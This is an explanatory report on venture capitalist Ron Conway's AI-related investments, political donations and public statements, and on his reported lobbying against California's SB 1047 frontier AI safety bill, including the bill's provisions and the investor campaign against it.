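# Ron Conway's AI political spending and his opposition to state AI safety bills

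## Who Ron Conway is and where his political influence comes from

Ron Conway (born 1951) is an American venture capitalist, the founder of the San Francisco investment firm SV Angel, and a major donor to the Democratic Party. Since 2024 he has been involved in several fights over state AI safety laws. He reportedly lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Conway also signed an investors' letter against New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. When Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political groups, launched in August 2025, its organisers named him as a backer.

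Conway has said little in public about AI policy, so people tend to explain his part in these fights by pointing to his investments and his friends in office. The evidence on both is less complete than they often make it sound.

### SV Angel

An angel investor puts his own money into a start-up very early, often before it has any revenue, in return for a small share of the company. A venture capital firm also buys shares in start-ups, but it uses a fund raised mostly from outside investors and keeps a cut of the profits. Conway has done both, at times under the same brand, which makes it harder to say what he personally owns.

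Conway worked in computer hardware before he became an investor. After earning a political science degree at San Jose State, he worked in marketing at National Semiconductor from 1973 to 1979. He then co-founded Altos Computer Systems and took it public in 1982, according to *Ron Conway*, a biography from the veterans' charity Swords to Plowshares. He began backing internet companies in the 1990s and ran a set of funds, Angel Investors LP, from 1998 to 2005. According to SV Angel's *Our Founder's Story*, he and the investor Ram Shriram helped arrange Google's Series A, its first big round of venture funding.

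Conway has backed an unusually large number of companies. An old Stanford profile, STVP's *Ron Conway*, lists over 240 start-ups in the late 1990s alone, including Google and PayPal, and over 100 in the years after that. For the firm, the investment database Unicorn Nest's *SV Angel* listed 1,481 investments in 1,106 companies as of November 2024. Another count gives Conway himself 650 or more; databases differ in what they count as an investment and whom they credit with it. Jenkins (2020), in *Silicon Valley investing legend Ron Conway on the lessons learned from Napster*, reported that Conway told a conference that about 60% of the companies he backs go out of business, and that he called it "a hits-driven business".

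SV Angel led 13 of those 1,481 investments, less than 1%. The lead investor in a funding round negotiates the price, usually puts in the most money and often takes a seat on the board. SV Angel nearly always invests a smaller amount in a round led by someone else. So Conway rarely controls the companies he invests in, but he has small stakes in a great many of them and personally knows the people who run them. On the firm's website he describes his style as "hyper-engaged, founder-focused, and community-oriented", and says that he and his team step in when things get tough for a founder.

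The best-known recent example of Conway's influence came in November 2023, after the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman first thought of starting another AI company. According to Fortune (2025), Conway and Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, helped talk him out of it, and he returned to OpenAI within days. Conway didn't need shares in OpenAI to have this influence, because Altman listened to him.

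Conway launched SV Angel as a venture firm in 2009 with David Lee, who later became its sole managing partner. Lee left abruptly in May 2015, and Conway and his son Topher took over as co-managing partners (Fortune, 2015). In 2018 they stopped raising money from outsiders. *Why Prominent Seed Firm SV Angel Will Not Raise a New Fund* (Marinova, 2018) reported that they would invest their own money and keep the SV Angel name. This arrangement lasted until March 2022, when the firm announced a $269 million growth fund, which invests in larger, more mature companies. Managing partner Ashvin Bachireddy heads the fund. According to SV Angel, he previously ran growth-stage investing at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that also opposed SB 1047.

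In April 2026 Conway announced that he had a rare cancer and that treatment would take about a year. He would step back from some business responsibilities but stay involved with SV Angel, according to Hoodline's *S.F. Power Broker Ron Conway Vows To Fight After Rare Cancer Reveal* (2026). His sons Topher and Ronny, both managing partners, were to take the lead, so the firm's investments since then are not necessarily his own decisions.

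### His stakes in AI companies

Critics' most repeated claim about Conway is that he "owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic, and Mistral". Anthropic is the American developer of the Claude models, and Mistral is a French rival to both companies. The wording comes from *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an angry opinion piece in support of SB 1047 that the AI policy publication Transformer ran after the bill was vetoed. The piece doesn't include dates or sizes for the stakes.

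The investor database F4 Fund lists six AI companies in SV Angel's portfolio: OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Character.AI (chatbots with personalities), Hugging Face (a site for sharing models) and Cerebras (AI chips). This matches Transformer on the three labs but not on the owner, which the database gives as the firm. Such databases tend to copy from press reports and from one another, so the two sources together are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

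The reported stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral are quite likely real, given how widely SV Angel invests, but they are unconfirmed. On the firm's website, Conway names Google, Twitter, Meta, Airbnb, Coinbase, Stripe and Pinterest "and more", so the absence of the newer labs proves little. Google and Meta do build frontier models, the most capable and expensive kind, but he invested in both when they were small internet companies and may no longer hold shares. An announcement from one of the labs, or a statement from SV Angel about a particular funding round, would settle whether the firm invested.

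Whose money SV Angel would have used depends on when it bought in. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and only set up an arm that could take investors' money in 2019, and Anthropic was founded in 2021. A stake in either bought before March 2022 would probably be family money, because the Conways were then investing for themselves, though SV Angel also used special purpose vehicles in those years, which are one-off funds that pool several investors' money to buy into a single company. Mistral was founded in 2023, after the growth fund had opened, and F4 Fund describes the growth fund's strategy as centred on AI infrastructure and frontier labs. A Mistral stake could easily belong to that fund, and so mostly to its outside investors, with the firm's partners taking a share of any profit.

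Conway would gain from a rise in the labs' value either way, so this distinction matters less for judging a conflict of interest than the size of his stake, and no figure for that is public. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported SB 1047 and was bitter about the veto, wrote that Conway has "some AI investments, but no more than a lot of other people". Its author also admitted to not fully understanding why Conway opposed the bill. Conway's opposition is also hard to infer from his portfolio, because OpenAI opposed SB 1047 while Anthropic came to support it after amendments, so an investor with shares in both had no single company position to follow.

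SV Angel's more typical AI investments are in companies little known outside the industry. In June 2026, according to F4 Fund, it joined a $30 million round for Sandstone, which makes AI software for in-house lawyers, and a $33 million round for Ornn, a marketplace for computing power. Other firms led both rounds. If Conway has a financial interest in AI policy, it depends at least as much on the whole sector's growth as on the fortunes of three labs.

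### San Francisco, Sacramento and Washington

om.co's *Wishes for Ron Conway* (2026), a post by the technology writer Om Malik, describes Conway as one of the most politically and socially connected people in Silicon Valley. He built much of that standing in San Francisco's city politics. In 2011 he was the largest single backer of Ed Lee's successful campaign for mayor and raised $600,000 for it through committees that were separate from the campaign itself. Reporters later asked whether Lee's city hall had favoured companies in which Conway held shares. The following year Conway founded sf.citi, a group that speaks for the technology industry in the city. In 2014 he and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a fellow investor in Airbnb, put $685,000 between them behind David Chiu in a close race for the state Assembly.

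Conway also gives outside San Francisco, and his giving does not follow a simple rule. In the first quarter of 2024, he and his sons supplied half of the cash that one committee raised to recall Sheng Thao, the Democratic mayor of Oakland. Nationally, he supports Democrats much more predictably. He has attacked Donald Trump over guns and immigration, and he reportedly spent more than $1 million, and raised millions more, to help Democrats win the House of Representatives in 2018. *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies* (Gerut, 2024) reports that he gave about $500,000 to two funds connected with Kamala Harris in the 2024 presidential race. In October 2025, he quit the board of the Salesforce Foundation after Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, urged Trump to send the National Guard to San Francisco (Fortune, *Ron Conway skewers Marc Benioff in board resignation*,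 2025).

Democratic officials can easily dismiss most tech investors who loudly fight regulation as opponents. Conway is harder to dismiss because he sides with these officials on nearly everything else and donates to their campaigns.

Conway also benefits from being in San Francisco. Newsom was the city's mayor before he held state office. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, has represented the city in Congress for decades, and the 2018 Democratic win that Conway helped fund made her Speaker for a second time. Transformer describes Conway as close to both of them, and Astral Codex Ten calls him one of Newsom's closest allies and biggest donors. Both descriptions come from supporters of SB 1047 who were explaining a defeat and had a reason to overstate their opponents' connections. Conway's donations make some relationship with Pelosi and Newsom very plausible, but it is much less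 certain how close he is to them or how often either takes his advice.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, also represents San Francisco. He is a moderate by the city's standards, as Lee and Chiu were when Conway backed them against candidates to their left. One would expect Conway to have supported Wiener before 2024, but shared politics is not evidence of a donation, and confirming any amount would require a campaign filing.

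The favour Newsom's critics bring up most is Conway's help against the 2021 recall. After Newsom broke his own COVID rules by attending a dinner at an expensive restaurant, his opponents gathered enough signatures to force a vote on removing him. He won comfortably that September. The blog Astral Codex Ten says that Conway helped organise the big technology companies against the recall and personally gave $200,000 to the campaign to keep Newsom in office, and that he therefore "plausibly leads the list of people the Governor owes favors to".

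The $200,000 figure is believable, since Conway has spent more than that on a mayoral race. But the post relies on anonymous sources who had campaigned for SB 1047, and it appeared three years after the recall. California requires campaign committees, including recall committees, to report their donors to the state by name, so a gift of this size should have left a public entry with a date and an amount. Without that entry, the figure is reported but unconfirmed. Conway's organising work is harder to document, and it may have been worth more to Newsom than the money. The claim that Newsom owed him a favour is a guess about the governor's state of mind, and Newsom could have been grateful to Conway and still vetoed the bill for other reasons.

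### How the political money works

American election law limits what one person may give a candidate directly. The federal limit is $3,500 per election in the 2025–26 cycle, a trivial sum for someone as rich as Conway. Large donors therefore mostly pay for independent expenditures, which are spending for or against a candidate that is not coordinated with any campaign. The committees that raised $600,000 for Ed Lee did this at the city level. In federal elections, donors usually do it through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs must disclose their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the names.

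A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may do political advocacy, such as advertising for or against a bill, and generally need not name its donors publicly. If a donor gives to a 501(c)(4) that then gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing will normally list the nonprofit, and the public may never learn who the donor was. Leading the Future includes both super PACs and a 501(c)(4), so a person could have given to it even if their name doesn't appear in the FEC's records.

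Political groups often launch by announcing a large total and a list of prominent backers. Money that these announcements say a donor has promised is a commitment. A disclosed contribution is a payment listed in a filing to the FEC or a state regulator, with the donor, date and amount. Donors can pay a commitment late, in instalments, through a company or nonprofit, or not at all, so it may not match their disclosed contributions. If a group announces only a combined total, dividing it by the number of backers doesn't show how much each one promised.

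The last term is preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Congress can pass a law that forbids states to make their own rules on a subject. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act were both state measures, so their opponents had to fight each one separately, before a different legislature and governor. A preemptive federal law on AI could undo such measures in every state at once. It could replace them with strict national rules or with almost none, so people who favour preemption may disagree about how much regulation they want.

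## What Conway has said in public about AI

Conway's longest known public statement on AI is *Build AI for a Better Future*, an open letter of fewer than 300 words that he and his firm, SV Angel, released on 4 March 2024. Silicon Republic (2024) credited them with writing it, while other outlets reported only that they had started it. Hundreds of people and companies signed it, so it is safest to treat the letter as a statement Conway agrees with, though not necessarily in his own words.

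### The open letter

The signatories begin by calling on everyone to "build, broadly deploy, and use AI". They write that the purpose of AI is "for humans to thrive much more than we could before", which hardly anyone on either side of the AI safety debate would object to. "Broadly deploy" is a little more contentious, because some people who worry about the most capable models want developers to withhold a model, or limit it to a few users, until they have tested it properly. The letter doesn't cover when that might be right.

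Five examples of benefits come next: tutors, translation tools, help with medical diagnosis, faster scientific research, and assistants that people can talk to. These are fairly modest, and early versions of all five existed by 2024. The forecast has no dates or figures, so it is hard to hold anyone to it. It also omits people who might lose out, such as human tutors and translators.

The signatories come closest to making an argument when they compare AI with older technologies. They accept that AI is unique in adding directly to human thought, but they expect its effects to be "more akin to" those of the printing press, the combustion engine, electricity and the internet. They don't say what they were contrasting these with, but they probably had in mind pandemics and nuclear war, which researchers and executives had listed alongside AI in a well-known statement on extinction risk nine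 months earlier.

If the comparison holds, society will have time to adapt. Early cars and early wiring killed people, and governments responded over decades with driving licences, seat belts and safety codes. No single accident put everyone in danger. People who fear an AI catastrophe dispute that the same is true of AI, because they think the first serious failure of a very capable system could be too big to learn from. The letter contains no reply to them. The comparison also doesn't count against regulation, since governments now regulate cars and electricity closely.

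The signatories then describe a "collective responsibility" to make choices that "maximize AI's benefits and mitigate the risks". They list the people who can help shape AI as those who use it to create and learn, build products on top of it, apply it to humanity's biggest problems, or share their hopes and concerns. The list gives members of the public who are worried about AI no role beyond sharing their concerns. It omits legislators, regulators and the companies that train the underlying models, although several of those companies signed the letter.

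The letter gives no example of a risk and mentions no existing or proposed law. Its one commitment is to "building AI that will contribute to a better future for humanity", and it is hard to think of anything an AI company could do that would clearly break it. No one could have predicted from the letter alone whether Conway would support SB 1047.

### Who signed it

Silicon Republic counted 285 signatories the day after the release, and other early reports put the number above 300. By 1 August 2026 the letter's page listed 701. Anyone can add a name through a form on the page, so the total is weak evidence of support within the industry. The list of companies is more impressive and includes OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Salesforce, Databricks, Scale AI and Stability AI, and also the start-up programme Y Combinator and the investment firm Khosla Ventures.

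Of the six AI companies that F4 Fund lists in SV Angel's portfolio, four signed: OpenAI, Mistral, Character.AI and Hugging Face. The other two, Anthropic and the chipmaker Cerebras, are not among the organisations on the page, but Conway may not have asked them to sign. The page displays only a few dozen of the 701 signatories, so individual Anthropic employees could have signed without appearing there.

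Many companies added a short note next to their name, and most of these notes are advertising. OpenAI gave its number of weekly users, and Mistral described its open models as the most capable available. The coding company Replit came closest to taking a position on risk, referring to "the manageable challenges" that AI represents.

### How people received it

Critics faulted the letter mostly for being vague. A VentureBeat column called it "a deflated, flat cake" and asked whom it was for and why it had come out then. The column said the public wanted answers on subjects including privacy, bias, jobs, elections and warfare, none of which the letter addressed. The linguist Emily Bender wrote a parody in which the signatories call on everyone to give up their data and accept more precarious work.

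Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, made a more substantial criticism in the same column. She said that between 2017 and 2021, technology workers had used open letters to demand changes from their employers, such as an end to Google's work with the Pentagon. This time the employers themselves were signing the letter, and they already had the power to make whatever changes they thought necessary. In her view, they disclaimed that power by calling on "everyone". She wanted clear commitments to measure and report progress.

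TechTarget's *Open letter promising better AI for the future lacks action* quotes two academics on the letter. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington said it made him furious and called it "a nothing letter". Michael Bennett, an AI policy adviser at Northeastern University, agreed that it had no "regulatory teeth". Elon Musk had sued OpenAI days earlier for allegedly abandoning its founding mission, and Bennett thought the letter felt a bit like public relations for the company, though he noted that OpenAI didn't seem to have initiated it. He also bet that the letter would grow in significance over the following weeks and become part of a broader industry strategy. The letter itself doesn't seem to have done so. More than two years later, its page still had no list of commitments or progress report.

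The letter bound nobody, but a fair answer to the charge that it was pointless is that Conway meant it as a statement of purpose, not a code of conduct. Sam Altman's praise fits this reading. He posted that he was "excited for the spirit of this letter, and ron's leadership in rallying the industry". Conway had persuaded fierce competitors to sign the same text, and a more specific one would surely have lost some of them.

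Two letters from 2023 are useful comparisons. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published a call for all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, and anyone could check whether a lab had complied. The extinction statement, published in May, was a single sentence, shorter than Conway's letter, and also contained no plan. But its signatories named a particular risk and called for the world to make it a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", a claim people can dispute. The SV Angel letter could have been more specific without being longer.

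Altman signed the extinction statement (Davalos, 2024, *OpenAI signs open letter to build AI responsibly*), and OpenAI later signed Conway's SV Angel letter. One can evidently endorse both, so the letter's optimism doesn't show that Conway dismisses catastrophic risk.

### His other statements

Conway's most forceful public words on AI are about the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman. On 17 November 2023, the day of the firing, he posted on X that it was "a Board coup" of a kind not seen since Apple pushed out Steve Jobs in 1985. He called it shocking and irresponsible, and wrote that "it does not do right by Sam & Greg or all the builders in OpenAI". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day.

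The board had accused Altman of not being consistently candid with it and had given little further explanation. Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal*, reported an early theory that the dispute came from tension between OpenAI's nonprofit mission and its commercial success, and noted that the directors' duty was to develop safe and broadly beneficial AI rather than serve shareholders. Conway did not address in his post whether such a board should be able to remove a chief executive. He judged the decision within hours, by its effect on the founders and staff.

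Altman was milder about the board in a January 2025 blog post, where he described the episode as a failure of governance "by well-meaning people, myself included". He also thanked Conway and Brian Chesky for working around the clock, and wrote that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without them. Conway's spokespeople did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO and a 'legendary' VC saved OpenAI*.

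His long interviews are mostly about the history of Silicon Valley. He has appeared several times on a podcast hosted by Jessica Livingston, a co-founder of Y Combinator who also signed the open letter, and her colleague Carolynn Levy. The summary of the first interview, *Ron Conway, Founder, SV Angel* (22 May 2024), mentions an AI conference he had organised the month before. Band of Angels, an angel investing group that counts Conway as its earliest member, lists AI among the waves of technology he talks about there. Neither summary mentions policy.

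Later episodes covered Google (9 April 2025), Napster (30 May 2025) and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (28 April 2026), and together run for about five hours. Livingston and Levy's summaries in *The Social Radars* again don't mention AI policy, though a few lines can leave out much of a two-hour conversation. The hosts are also friendly interviewers who regard attacking a guest as "easy and boring", so they were unlikely to press him on a controversial subject.

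In the bank episode, Conway gives a detailed account, three years later, of his efforts during the bank's 2023 collapse to get the government to guarantee its customers' deposits. He describes his conversations with Nancy Pelosi, Kamala Harris and Senator Sherrod Brown. He is clearly comfortable persuading officials in private, and a person who can do that has less need to argue in public.

Conway has said very little about AI regulation in his own words. After the SB 1047 veto, he pledged to work with Newsom on "a responsible and safe AI regulatory framework", according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). This suggests that he accepts some regulation in principle, but the phrase is too vague to show which rules he would support. He also signed the investors' letter against the RAISE Act, which presents the signatories' shared arguments.

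There is no readily available statement from 2025 or 2026 in which Conway alone sets out a view on AI regulation, preemption or catastrophic risk, though he may have made one in an interview or post that attracted little attention. His name does come up in these years, as when Fortune (2025) listed him among the supporters of Leading the Future, but backing a political group doesn't mean agreeing with everything it says. A donor may care about only one of its aims, or give because a friend asked. Conway speaks readily about other subjects, including guns, immigration and Trump, so general shyness doesn't explain why he is quiet about AI.

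### Explanations of his stance

Conway's critics usually attribute his opposition to AI safety bills to his investments. They argue that a strict law would cost AI companies money or delay their products, which would lower the value of his shares in them. Transformer's opinion piece on the veto mentioned his reported stakes in AI labs alongside his reported lobbying but did not explicitly connect the two.

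His stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic don't fit the argument well, because OpenAI ended up opposing SB 1047 and Anthropic ended up supporting it. Nobody can say which lab's position would have suited him better without knowing how much he holds in each.

The financial explanation is still possible. A company's public position can differ from its shareholders' interests, and Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, might accept costs that an outside investor would rather avoid. Conway could have expected the bill to make both companies less valuable. He would also have an interest in the growth of the whole AI sector, whatever the individual labs wanted. That broader interest makes the critics' case more convincing, but nearly every technology investor in California shares it, so it explains little about Conway in particular.

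The main alternative explanation is that Conway sincerely believes in new technology and thinks governments should be slow to restrict it. His career would give him reason to think so. According to SV Angel, he chose in the early 1990s to focus only on internet companies, and the bet turned out extremely well. The open letter groups AI with earlier inventions, the last of which is the internet, where he made his name as an investor.

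People who are enthusiastic about AI and have a stake in it don't always share Conway's position. Musk backed SB 1047, as did xAI, the AI company he owned. His support delighted Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, because nobody could plausibly call Musk an enemy of progress. Musk was also in a bitter dispute with OpenAI, however, and may have had other motives.

Alexander was puzzled by Conway's opposition and wrote of the two explanations, "I could go either way here." He had noticed some signs of "pro-innovation opinions", but neither those nor the investments explained why the bill seemed to matter so much to Conway. Personal hostility to Scott Wiener, the bill's author, is an unlikely reason, because Conway had previously supported him, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*.

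Loyalty to founders might explain some of the intensity of Conway's opposition. In November 2023 he defended "Sam & Greg" (Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI), then spent days helping Altman get his job back. Less than a year later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Brockman and Conway have since both backed Leading the Future, and a mid-2026 article on the office website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, lists them among its donors. Friendship would explain why Conway sided with OpenAI over Anthropic, while his investments alone can't explain it. This is still a guess, since there is no public evidence that Altman or Brockman asked him to oppose the bill.

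Conway's motives are probably mixed. He became rich by backing new technology early, so his beliefs and financial interests have aligned for most of his career. Separating them would require a case where they conflicted, such as Conway supporting an AI rule that would cost his companies money or opposing one that would protect them from smaller rivals. There is no known example of either.

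## SB 1047 and Conway's reported lobbying against it

Conway has not publicly explained why he opposed SB 1047, so the best sources on the dispute are the bill itself and the complaints of other investors. Scott Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it in February 2024. Three organisations sponsored it, which in California means they helped shape and promote it: the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risks; the youth group Encode Justice; and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security Project Action. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Newsom then had a month to sign or veto it.

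### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), placed duties only on developers of very large models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations using computing power that cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter of 1 July to two of the bill's opponents, that no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations.

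The duties concerned "critical harms", including a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack with mass casualties, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it while acting with little human oversight and the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also did not cover bias, privacy or job losses.

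Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. The shutdown requirement covered only models and copies that the developer controlled, so it did not apply to a copy that someone else had downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. It had to publish a redacted version and show the attorney general the full one on request.

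Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. The bill's most restrictive provision barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such a harm, though the developer made that judgement itself and needed no licence or permission from the state.

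The bill would have required each developer, from 2026, to hire a third-party auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a failure of its safety controls that raised the risk of a critical harm. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required large data centres to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and begun planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

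The attorney general could sue over a breach of any of these duties, but could seek fines from a developer for safety violations only if they caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages or a court order requiring a developer to comply.

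Most of the bill's safety duties required only "reasonable care", so a disaster alone would not have made a developer liable. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how both compared with those of similar companies. Existing negligence law would have continued to apply, so people harmed by a model could still have sued on their own behalf.

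### The investors' objections and the replies

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) set up a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, and Y Combinator organised a protest letter from founders. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* covers both campaigns. On 6 August, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade body representing hundreds of firms, sent a more detailed list of complaints to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's Appropriations Committee (NVCA, 2024).

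Wiener substantially amended the bill nine days later, so several of the investors' objections don't apply to the version Newsom vetoed. Calvin listed the changes for the political arm of the Center for AI Safety in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

NVCA warned that developers risked imprisonment for misrepresenting what a model could do, because the bill then required them to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator went further and claimed that they could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false", since perjury requires a deliberate lie. Brookings explained that a California prosecutor would have to prove that the developer knew the statement was false. NVCA's claim was closer to the law than Y Combinator's. The amendments removed the perjury provision, so neither claim applied to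 the bill that was vetoed.

NVCA's objection to the safety standard had more substance. NVCA quoted a requirement that developers "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability, even allowing for later changes by other people. No developer can test every way others might alter its model. The final text largely met this objection by requiring reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, and counting only harms that the developer had caused or materially enabled. According to Calvin, the August amendments replaced the phrase "reasonable assurance", so NVCA may have been quoting an even older draft.

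The amendments gave the investors part of what they wanted on fines and shutdowns. They kept the 10% and 30% limits on fines but based them on the cost of computing power, whereas the formula NVCA had quoted used the cost of developing the model. They also restricted fines to cases of harm or imminent threat. NVCA had listed a "kill switch" among the penalties, and the amended bill no longer named shutdown as something a court could order, though developers still had to be able to shut down models they controlled. The amendments also dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that would have received developers' certifications.

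NVCA also argued that compliance would burden small start-ups most. Its own figures make this hard to accept, at least for the bill's direct effects. It reported that more than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups had raised $159 billion since 2020, an average of about $38 million each. That is too little to pay for a $100 million training run, and a few very large companies pull the average up. A start-up that builds on someone else's model could still suffer if the bill led large developers to release less, but that harm is indirect and much less certain.

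The investors also claimed that companies would leave California. Wiener replied that moving would not help, because the bill applied to anyone who did business in the state, wherever they were based. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect much the same, and one called the idea of an exodus "bullshit". Wiener's reply is convincing about the largest labs, but some founders might still have chosen another state because they expected more rules to follow.

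No amendment could have met NVCA's two remaining objections without turning SB 1047 into a different bill. NVCA wanted rules on particular high-risk uses of AI, not on the underlying models, and it wanted the federal government to set them. It pointed to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. The sponsors answered that Congress was too divided to act and that most of the labs' existing promises were voluntary. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than six months after the letter, which strengthened the sponsors' case.

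Other leading investors also opposed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had told Wiener on 2 August that it would hinder investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for the industry. On 12 September, after the amendments, NVCA (2024) asked Newsom for a veto. It no longer mentioned prison, but cited inconsistent regulation, compliance costs and liability, and warned that investment would move elsewhere. The investors still objected after winning most of the specific changes they wanted to the bill's text, which suggests that their main disagreement was over whether California should regulate frontier models at all.

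Conway may have agreed with some or all of this, but the association's president, Bobby Franklin, was the only person to sign either letter. Even if SV Angel belonged to the association, membership wouldn't show that Conway shared the association's view of a particular bill.

### What Conway reportedly did

The best evidence that Conway opposed SB 1047 is a news article from just after the veto, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, which names him with Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, among the wealthy venture capitalists who fought the bill. The copy that is easiest to find is a repost on a personal blog. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group whose director the article quotes, credits a Politico piece on the veto to Jeremy B. White and Lara Korte, under the headline "How California politics killed a nationally important AI bill". This is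 very probably the same article, since news sites often change their headlines. The repost may not match the original's exact wording, but there is no particular reason to doubt it.

White and Korte write that Conway "fought" the bill but don't report what he did. The word could mean that he called Newsom, encouraged other investors to do so, or only told people that he disliked the bill. White and Korte are much more specific about other opponents. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, wrote to Newsom and to the Assembly's speaker and personally urged legislators to reject the bill. Opponents also hired well-connected lobbying firms.

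White and Korte also quote Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, on how hard it is to take on "people like a Ron Conway or other mega-billionaires". The quote is useful because Stewart spoke under her own name and picked out Conway from a long list of opponents. But she was explaining a former employer's defeat, and she doesn't claim to have seen Conway lobby anyone.

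The evidence from Astral Codex Ten is weaker. Scott Alexander wrote only that Conway "apparently lobbied against the bill". His anonymous sources were well placed to hear about lobbying in Sacramento, but may have heard this second-hand. Alexander also refers readers to Politico for more of the story, so his post is not fully independent of Politico's article.

The most serious allegation is in the opinion piece that Transformer published after the veto. It says Conway "reportedly lobbied hard" against the bill and went as far as "seemingly threatening to ruin Wiener's career". "Reportedly" implies an earlier report, but the piece doesn't cite one and none has come to light. Conway is not known to have responded, and the allegation is unverified.

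"Seemingly" also leaves it unclear what happened. Conway might have made an explicit threat, or he might have told Wiener that he would stop supporting him, which donors are entitled to do and often do. Or someone might have passed on an angry remark that was exaggerated in the retelling. Conway had supported Wiener before, so even a mild warning could have sounded threatening. Wiener could clear up much of this by describing any conversation they had.

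A later profile makes it more plausible that Conway lobbied privately, but doesn't confirm it. Capitol Weekly ranked him 80th on its list of the 100 most influential people in Californian politics outside elected office, and described him as someone Newsom listens to "on all things tech". It also said he tends not to appear at the Capitol himself, so if he influenced SB 1047, he probably did it by phone or through other people.

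Official records may do little to confirm Conway's reported lobbying. California requires paid lobbyists and their clients to disclose which bills they worked on, but someone who calls the governor on his own behalf is not a paid lobbyist. The state's public records law also exempts letters to the governor. Signed letters registering opposition to the bill are easier to check. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, citing a state Senate analysis, reports that more than 150 people and organisations registered their opposition, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one. Such analyses usually name everyone they count, so an entry for Conway or SV Angel would document his opposition. Neither White and Korte nor Transformer's piece mentions a letter from him.

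Conway therefore almost certainly opposed the bill and probably lobbied against it in private. How hard he lobbied, whom he spoke to and what he said are unknown.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom's official reason for vetoing the bill was that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote in his veto letter, quoted by GZERO Media, that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

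Supporters of the bill found this hard to believe. Alexander pointed out that opponents had spent months worrying that the bill would reach small models, and that nobody had rejected it for leaving them out. One of his sources suggested more charitably that Newsom may have wanted to regulate what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. NVCA had asked for the same thing in August. The veto letter is therefore consistent with Newsom having listened to investors, though he could have gotten this view from academics or his own staff.

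Newsom also had a long record of protecting the technology industry. He had already rejected restrictions on self-driving trucks with a similar argument about competitiveness. In the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), the union leader Lorena Gonzalez said Newsom thinks even smart regulations slow things down. "His favorite word is 'innovation,'" she said. He did sign several other AI bills that September, including one on political deepfakes. But White and Korte called the SB 1047 veto one of his least surprising decisions of the year, which makes it weaker evidence that anyone changed his mind.

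California's finances also gave Newsom a reason not to sign the bill, apart from any interest in donations. The state depends heavily on income tax from rich residents, whose earnings rise and fall with technology shares. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill against so much organised local opposition, "let alone from the industry that drives the most pronounced swings" in that revenue. NVCA made a similar point in August, when California had a budget deficit.

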